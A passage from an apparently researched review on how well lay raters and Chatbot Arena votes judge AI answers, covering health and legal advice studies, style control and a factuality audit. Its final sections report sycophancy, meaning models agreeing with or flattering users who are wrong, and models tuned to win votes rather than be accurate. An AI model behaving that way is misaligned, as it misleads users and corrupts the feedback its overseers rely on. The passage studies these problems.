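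*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) suggests that people without medical knowledge judge health advice partly by whether it matches what they expect. In an experiment, 1,502 US adults rated advice that the researchers considered accurate, some of which fitted common expectations and some of which did not. For chest discomfort, the expected advice was to go to the emergency room, and the unexpected advice was to treat acid reflux, because the details made a heart attack unlikely. Participants rated the expected advice as more credible, by 0.48 points out of 5 for chest discomfort and 0.20 points for a question about diet and cholesterol.

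If people judge advice by whether it fits what they already believe, they will reject a chatbot that tells them to ignore a worsening symptom, but they will do worse when the error is plausible or the truth is surprising. This would reconcile the two medical studies, although Landrum and colleagues did not test inaccurate advice. Their participants also had good reason to be wary of the advice on chest pain, since an unnecessary trip to hospital is a much smaller mistake than staying at home with a heart attack.

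### The same answers, rated by both groups

Lay people and sleep experts differed only modestly in their preferences in *ChatGPT vs. sleep disorder specialist responses to common sleep queries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024). Both groups rated answers to 140 questions from the Korean Sleep Research Society's website without knowing whether a specialist or ChatGPT had written them. Overall, lay people preferred ChatGPT's answers 54.3% of the time, and the experts preferred the specialists' answers 56.0% of the time.

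Both groups rated ChatGPT's answers as more emotionally supportive than the specialists', by about a third of a point out of 5. Lay people found ChatGPT's answers slightly clearer, while experts found the specialists' clearer. Lay people also rated ChatGPT's answers as more medically helpful, at 3.79 against 3.44 for the specialists'. Experts rated the specialists' answers at 3.70 for medical helpfulness. ChatGPT's answers averaged 187 words and the specialists' 113, so length may have influenced the lay raters, as it did WebGPT's raters.

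Other researchers have found that people see AI answers as more empathetic. Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, reviewed ten studies and found that AI answers scored significantly higher for empathy in five of six direct comparisons with physicians. In the four studies whose results they could combine, AI had a large advantage of about one standard deviation. They found no randomised controlled trials.

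*ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* (Skjuve, Følstad and Brandtzaeg, 2026) compared how 123 Norwegians aged 16 to 20 and 31 health professionals rated answers to questions from ung.no, a government website where young people ask for advice anonymously. Participants saw an answer by GPT-4 and one by a professional, without knowing which was which. They rated how well each answer acknowledged the feelings of the person asking, how well it addressed the question, how clear it was and how useful its advice was.

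The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly on any of these criteria after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. But the young people rated ChatGPT's answers significantly higher than those written by professionals for relevance and usefulness, while the professionals rated the two sources about the same. Among the young people, 52% chose ChatGPT and 19% chose the human answers, compared with 42% and 35% of the professionals. With only 31 professionals, a difference of that size between the groups could be due to chance.

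Both groups liked concrete advice and text that was easy to follow, but the professionals found more to criticise. Among them, 61% complained that an answer was too long, too complicated or otherwise hard to take in, compared with 16% of the young people. The professionals were also more likely to object when ChatGPT brought up medical diagnoses. They all worked for ung.no, so they may have been applying the website's own guidelines. The young people were closer to the intended readers.

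No one in the Norwegian study or the sleep study was asked to look for factual errors. To protect the young participants, Skjuve and colleagues also left out questions about suicidal thoughts, eating disorders and sexual abuse, where bad advice could do the most damage. The agreement between the groups is therefore about tone and usefulness on milder problems, and does not show that the young people could have spotted dangerous advice.

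The groups were further apart in a small test that covered accuracy. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) had five physicians and ten lay people rate several AI models' answers to questions like those patients ask. The physicians saw clear differences between the models in accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while the lay people liked all the models about equally. When raters see no difference, a reward model can learn little from their ratings. But ten people are too few to establish that lay raters in general would see no difference.

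Doctors also disagree among themselves. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), eye doctors compared answers by AMIE, Google's medical AI system, with answers by the doctors who had written up the cases. Residents (trainees) preferred AMIE 67% of the time, fellows (more advanced trainees) 55% and consultants 36%. The raters did not know who had written each answer, so bias against AI probably doesn't explain the difference, unless the consultants could recognise AMIE's style.

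The doctors' preferences also did not match their own detailed marks. Across all grades, they preferred AMIE in only 52.7% of comparisons, but when they scored each answer against set criteria, they judged the treatments appropriate in 82.3% of AMIE's answers and 54.0% of the human ones. Scoring against written criteria, which physicians now draw up for some AI training and testing, can evidently give a different result from asking which answer is better.

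### Legal advice from lawyers and from ChatGPT

*Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 288 people in total. The researchers wrote 18 questions about UK traffic, planning and property law, and had both ChatGPT and a specialist lawyer answer each one. Participants saw one of the two answers to each question and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on it.

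Participants who weren't told who had written the advice rated ChatGPT's at 7.23 and the lawyers' at 6.74. In a second experiment, new participants also rated ChatGPT's advice higher, but by less (7.08 to 6.82). When participants knew the source, the scores were 7.42 for ChatGPT and 7.30 for the lawyers, and the difference was no longer significant. Knowing the source mainly raised the lawyers' scores, perhaps because people felt they ought to trust a lawyer more.

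In the third experiment, participants judged whether a lawyer or an AI had written each answer. Given one of each, they would rank the lawyer's answer as more likely to be by a lawyer 59% of the time, slightly better than chance. People in the other experiments may therefore have preferred the AI's advice despite having some idea of who wrote it.

Schneiders and colleagues did not check whether any of the advice was correct, so the study does not show whether people were wrong to prefer ChatGPT's. Some of the answers suggest what a lay reader might miss. One question concerned a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT accepted this name and discussed unnecessary obstruction of the road. The lawyer worked out that the ticket probably came under the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, explained what section 5 of that act prohibits, and gave the maximum fine. Both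 answers mention a law and recommend seeing a solicitor, so a reader would have to look up the law to see that only the lawyer identified the right one.

ChatGPT's answers averaged 124 words against the lawyers' 170 and scored as harder to read on a standard formula, so neither length nor simplicity explains their appeal. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complicated language for quality. They also mention that lawyers tend to hedge and set out both sides, while language models often sound overconfident. They did not test either explanation. Like the HealthTap doctors, the lawyers were unpaid, and they wrote much shorter advice than they would normally give a client.

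### When people have to ask the question themselves

In all these experiments the questions were already written, and participants only judged the answers. Real users must also describe their problem, and this step can fail even when the model can give the right answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole process in a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Doctors helped write ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. Participants had to work out what might be wrong and what to do, such as calling a doctor or going to hospital. Some used a chatbot based on a model from OpenAI, Meta or Cohere, and a control group used whatever source they liked.

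| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group. The models' answers often mixed good and bad recommendations, and participants struggled to tell them apart. The answers also varied greatly with the wording of the question, such as whether a participant mentioned that a headache had come on suddenly. The models tested are now well behind the best available, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But Bean and colleagues found that neither standard medical tests nor conversations with simulated users had predicted these failures, so a newer model's high test score is not enough to show that the problem is gone.

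People also leave out important facts when they ask for legal advice. *LexPilot* (2026) describes a pilot study in which eight law students and eight students from other subjects read about a civil case for two minutes and then wrote to a legal assistant from memory. The two groups wrote messages of similar length, but the law students included 86.6% of the details that experts considered essential, while the other students included 68.1%. The sample was small, and the students were recalling a stranger's case, which is different from describing their own.

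A doctor who rated such a conversation afterwards would see the same incomplete description. If someone with a sudden, severe headache asked only about "a headache", the doctor might approve of advice to rest and drink water, even though that advice was dangerous for that person.

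## Public votes in Chatbot Arena compared with experts and fact checks

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people ask AI models their own questions and vote on the answers. Voters are unpaid and get no instructions about what to value, so their votes resemble user feedback more than annotators' work. Researchers have compared the votes with the judgements of graduate students who looked facts up, and later with AI fact-checks of more than two million claims. The votes usually favour the same answer as a careful checker would, but a model's popularity is a poor guide to how often its statements are true.

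### From a vote to a ranking and to training data

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt, and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before choosing the better answer, calling a tie or marking both as bad, and sees the models' names only after voting. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), written by the team that runs the site, explains how these votes are turned into a ranking. The ranking uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which developers also use to fit reward models, but each score belongs to a whole model instead of a single answer. On the usual scale, a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time, and a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

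By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast about 240,000 votes. Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models. They probably know more about AI than the general public, but that doesn't help them judge an answer about a drug or a lease.

Each vote for one answer over another is a preference pair, so developers can train on it. Chiang and colleagues planned to release more than 100,000 of these pairs, and Wen and colleagues later used a reward model trained on Arena votes. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* describes a language model trained on the votes to predict which model people would prefer for a given prompt. The ranking also gives developers a reason to please Arena's voters, even if they never train on the votes. Every major AI company uses the ranking, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just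 became a 100 million dollar business*. By June 2026 the site, now a company called Arena, was selling evaluations at a rate of $100 million a year.

### Votes checked by graduate students

To test the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues took 160 battles (the site's word for comparisons) between GPT-4-Turbo and each of two weaker models. Two graduate students at the University of California, Berkeley, whom the researchers call experts, judged the same answers without knowing which model had written them. The researchers told the students to check facts carefully with tools such as search engines, and the students took three to five minutes per battle.

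| | Against Llama 2 13B | Against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Users agreed with each expert | 72.8%, 77.8% | 73.8%, 83.1% |
| Experts agreed with each other | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| Users preferred GPT-4-Turbo | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| Each expert preferred GPT-4-Turbo | 89.4%, 86.9% | 82.5%, 89.4% |

The experts disagreed with each other mostly over prompts that had no single correct answer. Chiang and colleagues estimate that users agreed with the experts 5 to 10 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other, and they attribute this gap mostly to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. The student experts were not specialists in every subject, so the gap probably reflects the time and care they spent on checking more than any difference in knowledge.

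These agreement rates look better than they are, because GPT-4-Turbo won most of the battles. If users and experts had each chosen it at random, as often as they actually did, they would still have agreed about 71% of the time on average, ignoring ties. They actually agreed 77% of the time. The two experts agreed with each other 85% of the time, compared with about 77% expected by chance. By this rough calculation, a single vote is only a weak guide to what a careful checker would prefer.

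The ranking was more reliable than the individual votes. Users and experts all ranked GPT-4-Turbo above both opponents, but its lead was smaller in the users' votes. Its lead over Llama 2, for example, was about 250 points from users and about 350 from experts. Careless mistakes that favour neither model narrow the gap between two models' scores without changing their order. But when two models are close, even a slight preference for one model's style can decide which ranks higher.

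### Taking style out of the ranking

In 2024 some of Arena's rankings puzzled its users. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, did surprisingly well, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many people's experience suggested. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, published that August, tested whether style was the reason. They added four features of style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

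P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

Here s is a model's score. Each z measures how far the two answers differ in length, headings, bold text or lists, and each γ is the weight that voters appear to give that feature. For length, z is the difference divided by the two answers' combined length, so an extra 20 tokens gives a z of 0.33 when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 500 and 520. Fitting the formula estimates the scores and weights together. If a model tends to win only when its answers are longer, fitting the formula attributes those wins to length and lowers the model's score.

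Length had by far the largest effect. With style control on, GPT-4o-mini and xAI's Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and the largest Llama 3.1 model rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

Li and colleagues warn that style control may also remove something of value, because setting out reasoning step by step makes an answer longer and often better, and the formula cannot separate the two effects. The importance of style also seems to vary by setting. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in August 2025 the site stopped applying style control by default to its ranking of models with web search, while it studied how style affects those votes.

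### Formatting as a bias and as a sign of quality

A later French study, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), examined style in much more detail. It analysed 137,293 French-language votes from Compar:IA, a government-run site that works much like Chatbot Arena, and measured only the text visible when each person voted.

Bold text had the strongest link to winning of any kind of formatting. When one answer used one standard deviation more bold text than the other (a typical amount of variation between answers), its odds of winning were 27% higher. The figure fell to 19% after the researchers accounted for other formatting, and to 11% after they also accounted for length and language, because the same answers tend to have all these features. In an otherwise even battle, 11% higher odds would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 52.6%. More varied vocabulary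 had a larger effect, with 17% higher odds.

These effects add up for a model that formats every answer heavily. When the researchers adjusted for all the features, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places. In July 2026, Compar:IA's own style control moved OpenAI's GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and a version of Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

Zilinskas and colleagues found no sign that removing the influence of formatting brings the ranking closer to tests of ability that do not depend on votes, as it should if formatting merely misled voters. The raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of what models can do. The correlation was 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after also adjusting for length and language. The formatting adjustment lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks they used, although each of these changes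 could be due to chance. The comparison with the index covered only 38 models and left out both GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, so it cannot show whether their large moves were improvements.

People have good reasons to like formatting. Zilinskas and colleagues cite an analysis of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people remember and apply what they read.

Other results are consistent with the idea that voters rely on formatting when they have little other information. Bold text raised the odds of winning by 30% when people voted after a single question, but by only 7% when they had asked at least one more. However, people chose whether to continue, so the two groups may differ in other ways. The link between bold text and winning was also strongest for politics, law and health, where many voters would struggle to check an answer, but the estimates for individual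 subjects are too imprecise to rank the subjects reliably.

Formatting probably both biases voters and indicates quality, and votes alone can't show how large each effect is. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side and running an experiment in which voters see the same content with different formatting.

### Tuning a model to win votes

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and entered a version of one of them, Maverick, in the Arena. After people questioned the entry, the site, then called LMArena, said on 8 April that the ranked version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the battles, added the version that people could download, and changed its rules.

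Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said in a podcast interview, which Willison also quoted, that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could reach the top of the rankings. He said the released version had no such tuning and ranked lower. This is unusually direct evidence that a developer can train a model to win more votes. It does not show whether the customised version was less accurate, because the rankings reflect only what voters preferred.

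In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused Chatbot Arena of giving large companies advantages. Several of these researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking. They found that Meta had tested 27 private versions in the Arena before releasing Llama 4. A developer who tests many versions and publishes only the best score benefits from luck as well as from learning what voters like. Arena replied that luck adds only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, enough to raise a win rate from 50% to 51.6%, and that this gain disappears as new votes come in. It argued that any larger gain must come from substantial improvements to the model. That is true if any change voters prefer counts as an improvement, but the Maverick episode shows why a developer might want to distinguish pleasing voters from improving the model.

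Singh and colleagues also tested what training on Arena data does to a model. They fine-tuned three copies of a small Cohere model on different mixtures of data, and had GPT-4o compare their answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult prompts from the Arena. They also gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU score |
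|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data greatly improved the AI judge's ratings of the model's answers, but did not improve the model's general knowledge. The imitation models of 2023 similarly gained ChatGPT's style without its knowledge. Arena objected that the test could not show how much a model would gain in the real ranking, because no human had voted in it. The training also used examples from battles instead of a reward model fitted to votes, so some of the improvement may come from practice on the kinds of questions Arena users ask, which would be useful to those users.

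### Expert prompts

If lay voters overlook faults that experts would notice, the ranking should change when voters know more about the subject. In November 2025, LMArena introduced Arena Expert, a separate ranking based on the 5.5% of prompts with the deepest reasoning and most specific detail. In December 2025, LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared the scores of 139 models on general and expert prompts, with style control applied.

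| Model | General prompts | Expert prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 |

The two models scored almost the same on general prompts, but on expert prompts Claude would be expected to win about 65% of the time, based on their scores. Versions of GPT-4o lost 29 to 39 points on expert prompts. Models that reason at length before answering gained a median of 15 points, while other models lost a median of 9.

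LMArena attributes the difference between the two rankings to experts' higher standards, but it selected prompts rather than people and did not test what the voters knew. Someone who writes a detailed question about tax law probably knows more about tax law than most voters do. The question is also harder, so a weaker model is more likely to give an answer that anyone could see was poor. Either more knowledgeable voters or harder prompts could explain the whole difference. Separating these explanations would take an experiment in which experts and lay people vote on the same answers to the same questions, as in the medical studies.

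### The factuality audit of July 2026

On 14 July 2026, Arena (2026) introduced a ranking that accounts for whether models' statements are true. To build it, the company ran by far the largest fact check of the answers its users vote on.

Arena drew battles at random and had software split each answer into separate claims. The software kept claims that someone could verify on the web, such as the age of the US president, and skipped opinions and fiction. A group of AI search agents then looked for evidence and gave each claim a probability of being true. Arena corrected these probabilities using a set of claims whose truth it had already established. For each battle it averaged the probabilities on either side and calculated a result:

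factuality result for A = 1 / (1 + e^−((p(A) − p(B)) / T))

Here p is the average probability that an answer's claims are true, and T is a constant that sets how much a given difference counts. A result of 0.5 is a tie, and a higher result favours A. If only one answer makes checkable claims, it ties when they are mostly true and loses when they are mostly false. A model therefore can't lose on factuality by declining to answer.

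The agents checked over 2 million claims. More than 1.3 million came from roughly 130,000 ordinary text battles, and more than 700,000 came from about 40,000 battles between models with web search. In the text battles, answers contained about five checkable claims on average, and 87% of the claims were true, which leaves roughly two false claims for every three answers. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) describes the checking as very pedantic, so many of these may be errors that few readers would care about. Models were least accurate on legal and government questions and reasonably accurate on medical ones.

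Arena then compared each model's score from votes with its factuality score and found a weak positive correlation. It called the two measures "largely orthogonal", meaning that one poorly predicts the other. OpenAI's and xAI's models generally held their place or rose when factuality counted for more, while Anthropic's and Google's held their place or fell. Recent models from Meta and Baidu fell sharply. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points, but some of that is expected when two measures are weakly related, because models at the top of one ranking tend to be less exceptional in the other.

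If voters preferred falsehood, and models differed in no other way that mattered to voters, the correlation would be negative. We would expect a correlation near zero if voters care about accuracy but also care about other things that vary more between models. For example, voters might slightly favour the more accurate of two answers and strongly favour the more complete one. If the models that write fuller answers also make a few more mistakes, the two preferences will partly cancel out in the models' average scores. Arena gives the example of a model that refuses to answer, which makes no false claims but gets few votes, even though the voters who reject it are not choosing falsehood.

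A long answer with nine true claims and one false one scores lower on factuality than an answer with a single true claim. A voter may notice the error and still reasonably prefer the long answer, or may miss it and be misled, and the vote looks the same in both cases.

The positive correlation does not prove that voters notice errors, either. Better models tend to get more facts right and write better, so voters who judged only the writing could produce the same result. Random mistakes by the AI fact-checkers, on the other hand, would make any real link look weaker. The correlation is between models' overall scores, so it does not show how often people chose the more accurate answer in a battle. A better test of whether voters detect errors would compare votes on answers that are similar in length, style and completeness but differ in accuracy.

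Whatever the reason for the weak link, a reward model trained on these votes would learn little about accuracy. Arena's figures over time partly fit this concern. Scores from votes have risen for nearly all developers' models, but only OpenAI's models also improved steadily in factuality. The factuality of Google's and Anthropic's models stayed about the same over the previous year. These companies train their models in many other ways, so the figures cannot show that votes were responsible.

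The new ranking, which users have to switch on, gives factuality a weight of 25% and votes 75%. Arena argues that this is enough to keep inaccurate models from the top without rewarding models that avoid saying anything. Style control lowers a model's score if its answers have a style that might mislead voters, whereas the factuality ranking penalises errors. Neither corrects for every reason a voter might be misled, such as liking an answer because it agrees with them.

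### Voters became harder to satisfy

Arena's voters have also changed over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models whose versions never changed. The share of votes marking both answers as bad averaged 17.1% overall, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that were often compared in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

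New voters do not fully explain the change. Votes from the same internet address became harsher over time, and people who arrived in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than those who had arrived in 2023. The increase also remained after the researchers accounted for the difficulty, language and subject of the prompts. They argue that people judge an answer against what they expect from AI in general, and that better models had raised those expectations. Voters may also have begun to read more closely and notice more flaws.

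The share of clear wins that went to the stronger model in each pair showed no trend in 2024. If voters had become much better at telling good answers from bad ones, that share would probably have risen. Chen and colleagues had no access to the text of the answers, so they could not test whether voters were catching more factual errors.

Choices between two answers are therefore safer to combine across years than verdicts on whether an answer is good enough, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An answer that earned a thumbs-up in 2023 might not have earned one a year later. Chen and colleagues show that developers can largely correct for voters becoming harsher by having people keep judging a fixed set of old models. They used other pairs of unchanged models to estimate how much harsher voters had become each month. Correcting for this reduced the average increase in "both are bad" votes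 from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

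## Whether preference data reward agreement with the user

Raters may also prefer an answer because it agrees with the person who asked. Training on their choices could then produce sycophancy, in which a model agrees with or praises users when it should correct them. Researchers proposed this explanation years before it became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users. Preference data do favour agreement slightly. In two of three large datasets, raters were slightly more likely to choose an answer that wrongly agreed with the user than one that did not. But models also learn sycophancy from other parts of training, so human raters are at most one cause.

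### Anthropic's preference data and reward model

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) began by showing that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were sycophantic. For example, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answers. The developers had trained all five partly on human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers.

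GPT-4 compared 15,000 of these pairs on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers fitted a logistic model, much like the reward model in the worked example, to predict the crowdworkers' choices from these features. It predicted 71.3% of choices in new pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model did. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. But truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of being chosen, and no single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points.

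Sharma and colleagues tested whether a reward model scores agreement above truth when the user is wrong. They collected 266 misconceptions and compared three replies to each: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive, sycophantic reply that agreed with the user. The reward model used for Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained on both human and AI judgements, scored the sycophantic reply higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction higher than the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time.

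This was a severe test because the researchers had used another Anthropic reward model to pick each sycophantic reply as the best of 4,096 attempts, and the bare corrections offered no supporting detail. Crowdworkers who could not look anything up also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Because these workers were judging replies to someone else's mistaken belief, their errors show that they could not always tell a good argument from a bad one, but not necessarily that they enjoy flattery.

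Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, the model being trained became more likely to praise writing that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when the researchers instead used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured fell. The first model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, which suggests that earlier training had contributed.

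### Agreement with users who are right and users who are wrong

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) had an AI grader judge whether each user's claim was valid before deciding whether an answer should have agreed with it, because agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. The grader also scored every answer from 0 (strongly challenges the user) to 6 (explicitly endorses the claim).

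They applied the grader to three datasets: HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, for which annotators in five countries chose among four answers. The table shows how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected answer, how often it was less agreeable, and the gap between these two rates in percentage points.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
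|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Ties were the most common result in all three. The gap also depended on what the user had claimed.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
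| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple explanation that human raters teach models to flatter. Much of the preference for agreement occurs when the user is right, and the preference varies with the raters and their instructions. HH-RLHF crowdworkers were instructed to choose as if they had written the request, while Arena voters had written it themselves.

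The results for Chatbot Arena fit the simple explanation better than this conclusion suggests, since the gap there was larger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The researchers reported any category with more than 100 comparisons, and at that size chance could easily move a gap by 10 points. Community Alignment also showed the bias in some cases. When the user's factual claim was invalid, the answers preferred by its American annotators were more agreeable by 10.1 points.

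### What the small gaps leave out

The researchers also report how often only the preferred answer agreed inappropriately with the user. The net gap between these cases and the reverse was 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. These gaps are small partly because both answers in a pair usually received the same verdict. Among pairs in which only one answer agreed inappropriately, the raters' preference for that answer looks stronger.

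| Raters chose the answer that | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrongly agreed with the user | 58% | 55% | 50% |
| wrongly challenged the user | 41% | 26% | 39% |

Wrongly agreeing with the user did not count against an answer overall, but wrongly challenging the user did. If raters had noticed the wrong agreement and objected to it, they would have chosen the answers containing it well under half the time. The answers in a pair also differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that raters chose answers because they agreed with the user. But training a reward model on these choices would do little to make it penalise sycophancy.

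A small bias can also grow in training, as happened with the WebGPT raters' slight preference for longer answers. When two answers in HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena differed in agreeableness, raters chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time. Suppose two answers differ only in agreeableness and the starting model writes them equally often. By the formulas in the first section, the trained model would then give the more agreeable answer 59% of the time with τ at 1, and 97% of the time with τ at 0.1. In Community Alignment, raters chose the more agreeable answer 52% of the time, and the trained model would give it 73% of the time with τ at 0.1.

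This calculation is too pessimistic if the bias varies from prompt to prompt, because optimisation also strengthens a preference for correction wherever there is one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the exact effect for a prompt that contains a false belief. If a share p of the starting model's answers agree with the belief, then in the notation used earlier

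change in the share that agree = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / m

Here m₁ is the average of e^(r/τ) over answers that agree with the user, m₀ is the average over answers that correct the user, and m is the average over all answers. Agreement rises if m₁ is greater than m₀ and falls if m₁ is smaller. If the starting model almost always corrects the user, p(1 − p) is close to zero and training changes the rate of agreement little. The exponential gives most weight to the highest rewards, so under strong optimisation a few very highly rated sycophantic answers can increase agreement even if corrections score better on average.

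Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with the user. They used prompts in which a user either suggested a wrong answer to a factual question or challenged a correct one. They had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on 30% to 40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

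Training on a dataset with even a small average bias can therefore lead a model to agree with mistaken users on many prompts. The experiment does not show that human raters caused the bias in these reward models, because reward models can also be trained on AI judgements. It also covers only factual questions, and the researchers had told the model which kind of reply to write.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since a rater who shares the user's mistake will prefer an answer that repeats it. The large gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena fits this conjecture but doesn't test it, because the three datasets differ in many other ways. An experiment could test it by having both the people who asked the questions and other people rate the same answers.

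### Can an AI grader tell when agreement is wrong?

The Meta study's results depend on whether its grader, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, can recognise an invalid claim. The researchers compared the grading method's verdicts on answers with those of two groups of people. The method matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 275 of 299 answers, and in all 24 disagreements the grader objected to an answer that the majority accepted. It also matched 92 of 99 verdicts agreed by five people with experience of interpreting rules for AI behaviour. Neither comparison separately checked whether the grader was right about the facts, and neither group consisted of specialists in the subjects discussed.

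AI graders often disagreed about the preference data. When the researchers added two other models as graders, any two of the three agreed 71% to 78% of the time on whether an answer was inappropriately agreeable, but only 54% to 61% of the time on which of two answers was more agreeable. The main grader judged 42% of answers inappropriately agreeable, compared with about 31% and 32% for the others. All three still rated preferred answers as more agreeable overall in every dataset, so the direction of that result is fairly secure. The figures for valid and invalid claims are less secure because the researchers did not repeat that breakdown with the other graders.

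A grader can look for evidence on a factual claim, but moral and interpersonal claims often depend on judgement. In one of the study's examples, a landlord has ignored black mould, and his tenant plans to ruin his ratings by posting fake reviews from several accounts. The researchers want an assistant to sympathise with the tenant but object to the fake reviews. Most people would probably agree with the researchers, but many family quarrels have no such clear answer.

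Graders can also mistake warmth for sycophancy. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets and found that preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's view of the situation. *FIGS* (2026) points out that the validation measure counts any acknowledgement of a user's feelings, even in a reply that goes on to disagree. Raters may prefer such replies because they are kind, and lay raters are well placed to judge kindness.

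Shapira and colleagues propose a remedy that faces the same difficulty. They would subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief, and they prove that the right penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the model as little as possible. They did not test the penalty in training. To apply it, developers would need to detect agreement reliably and know which of the users' beliefs are false, but their raters often could not identify the false beliefs.

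### Sycophancy from other sources

If human preferences were the main cause of sycophancy, it should rise mostly during preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They tested every copy for giving up a correct answer under pressure, siding with the user's opinions, and flattering people who ask for advice.

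Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest increase in OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came in a later stage that rewards answers for passing automatic checks.

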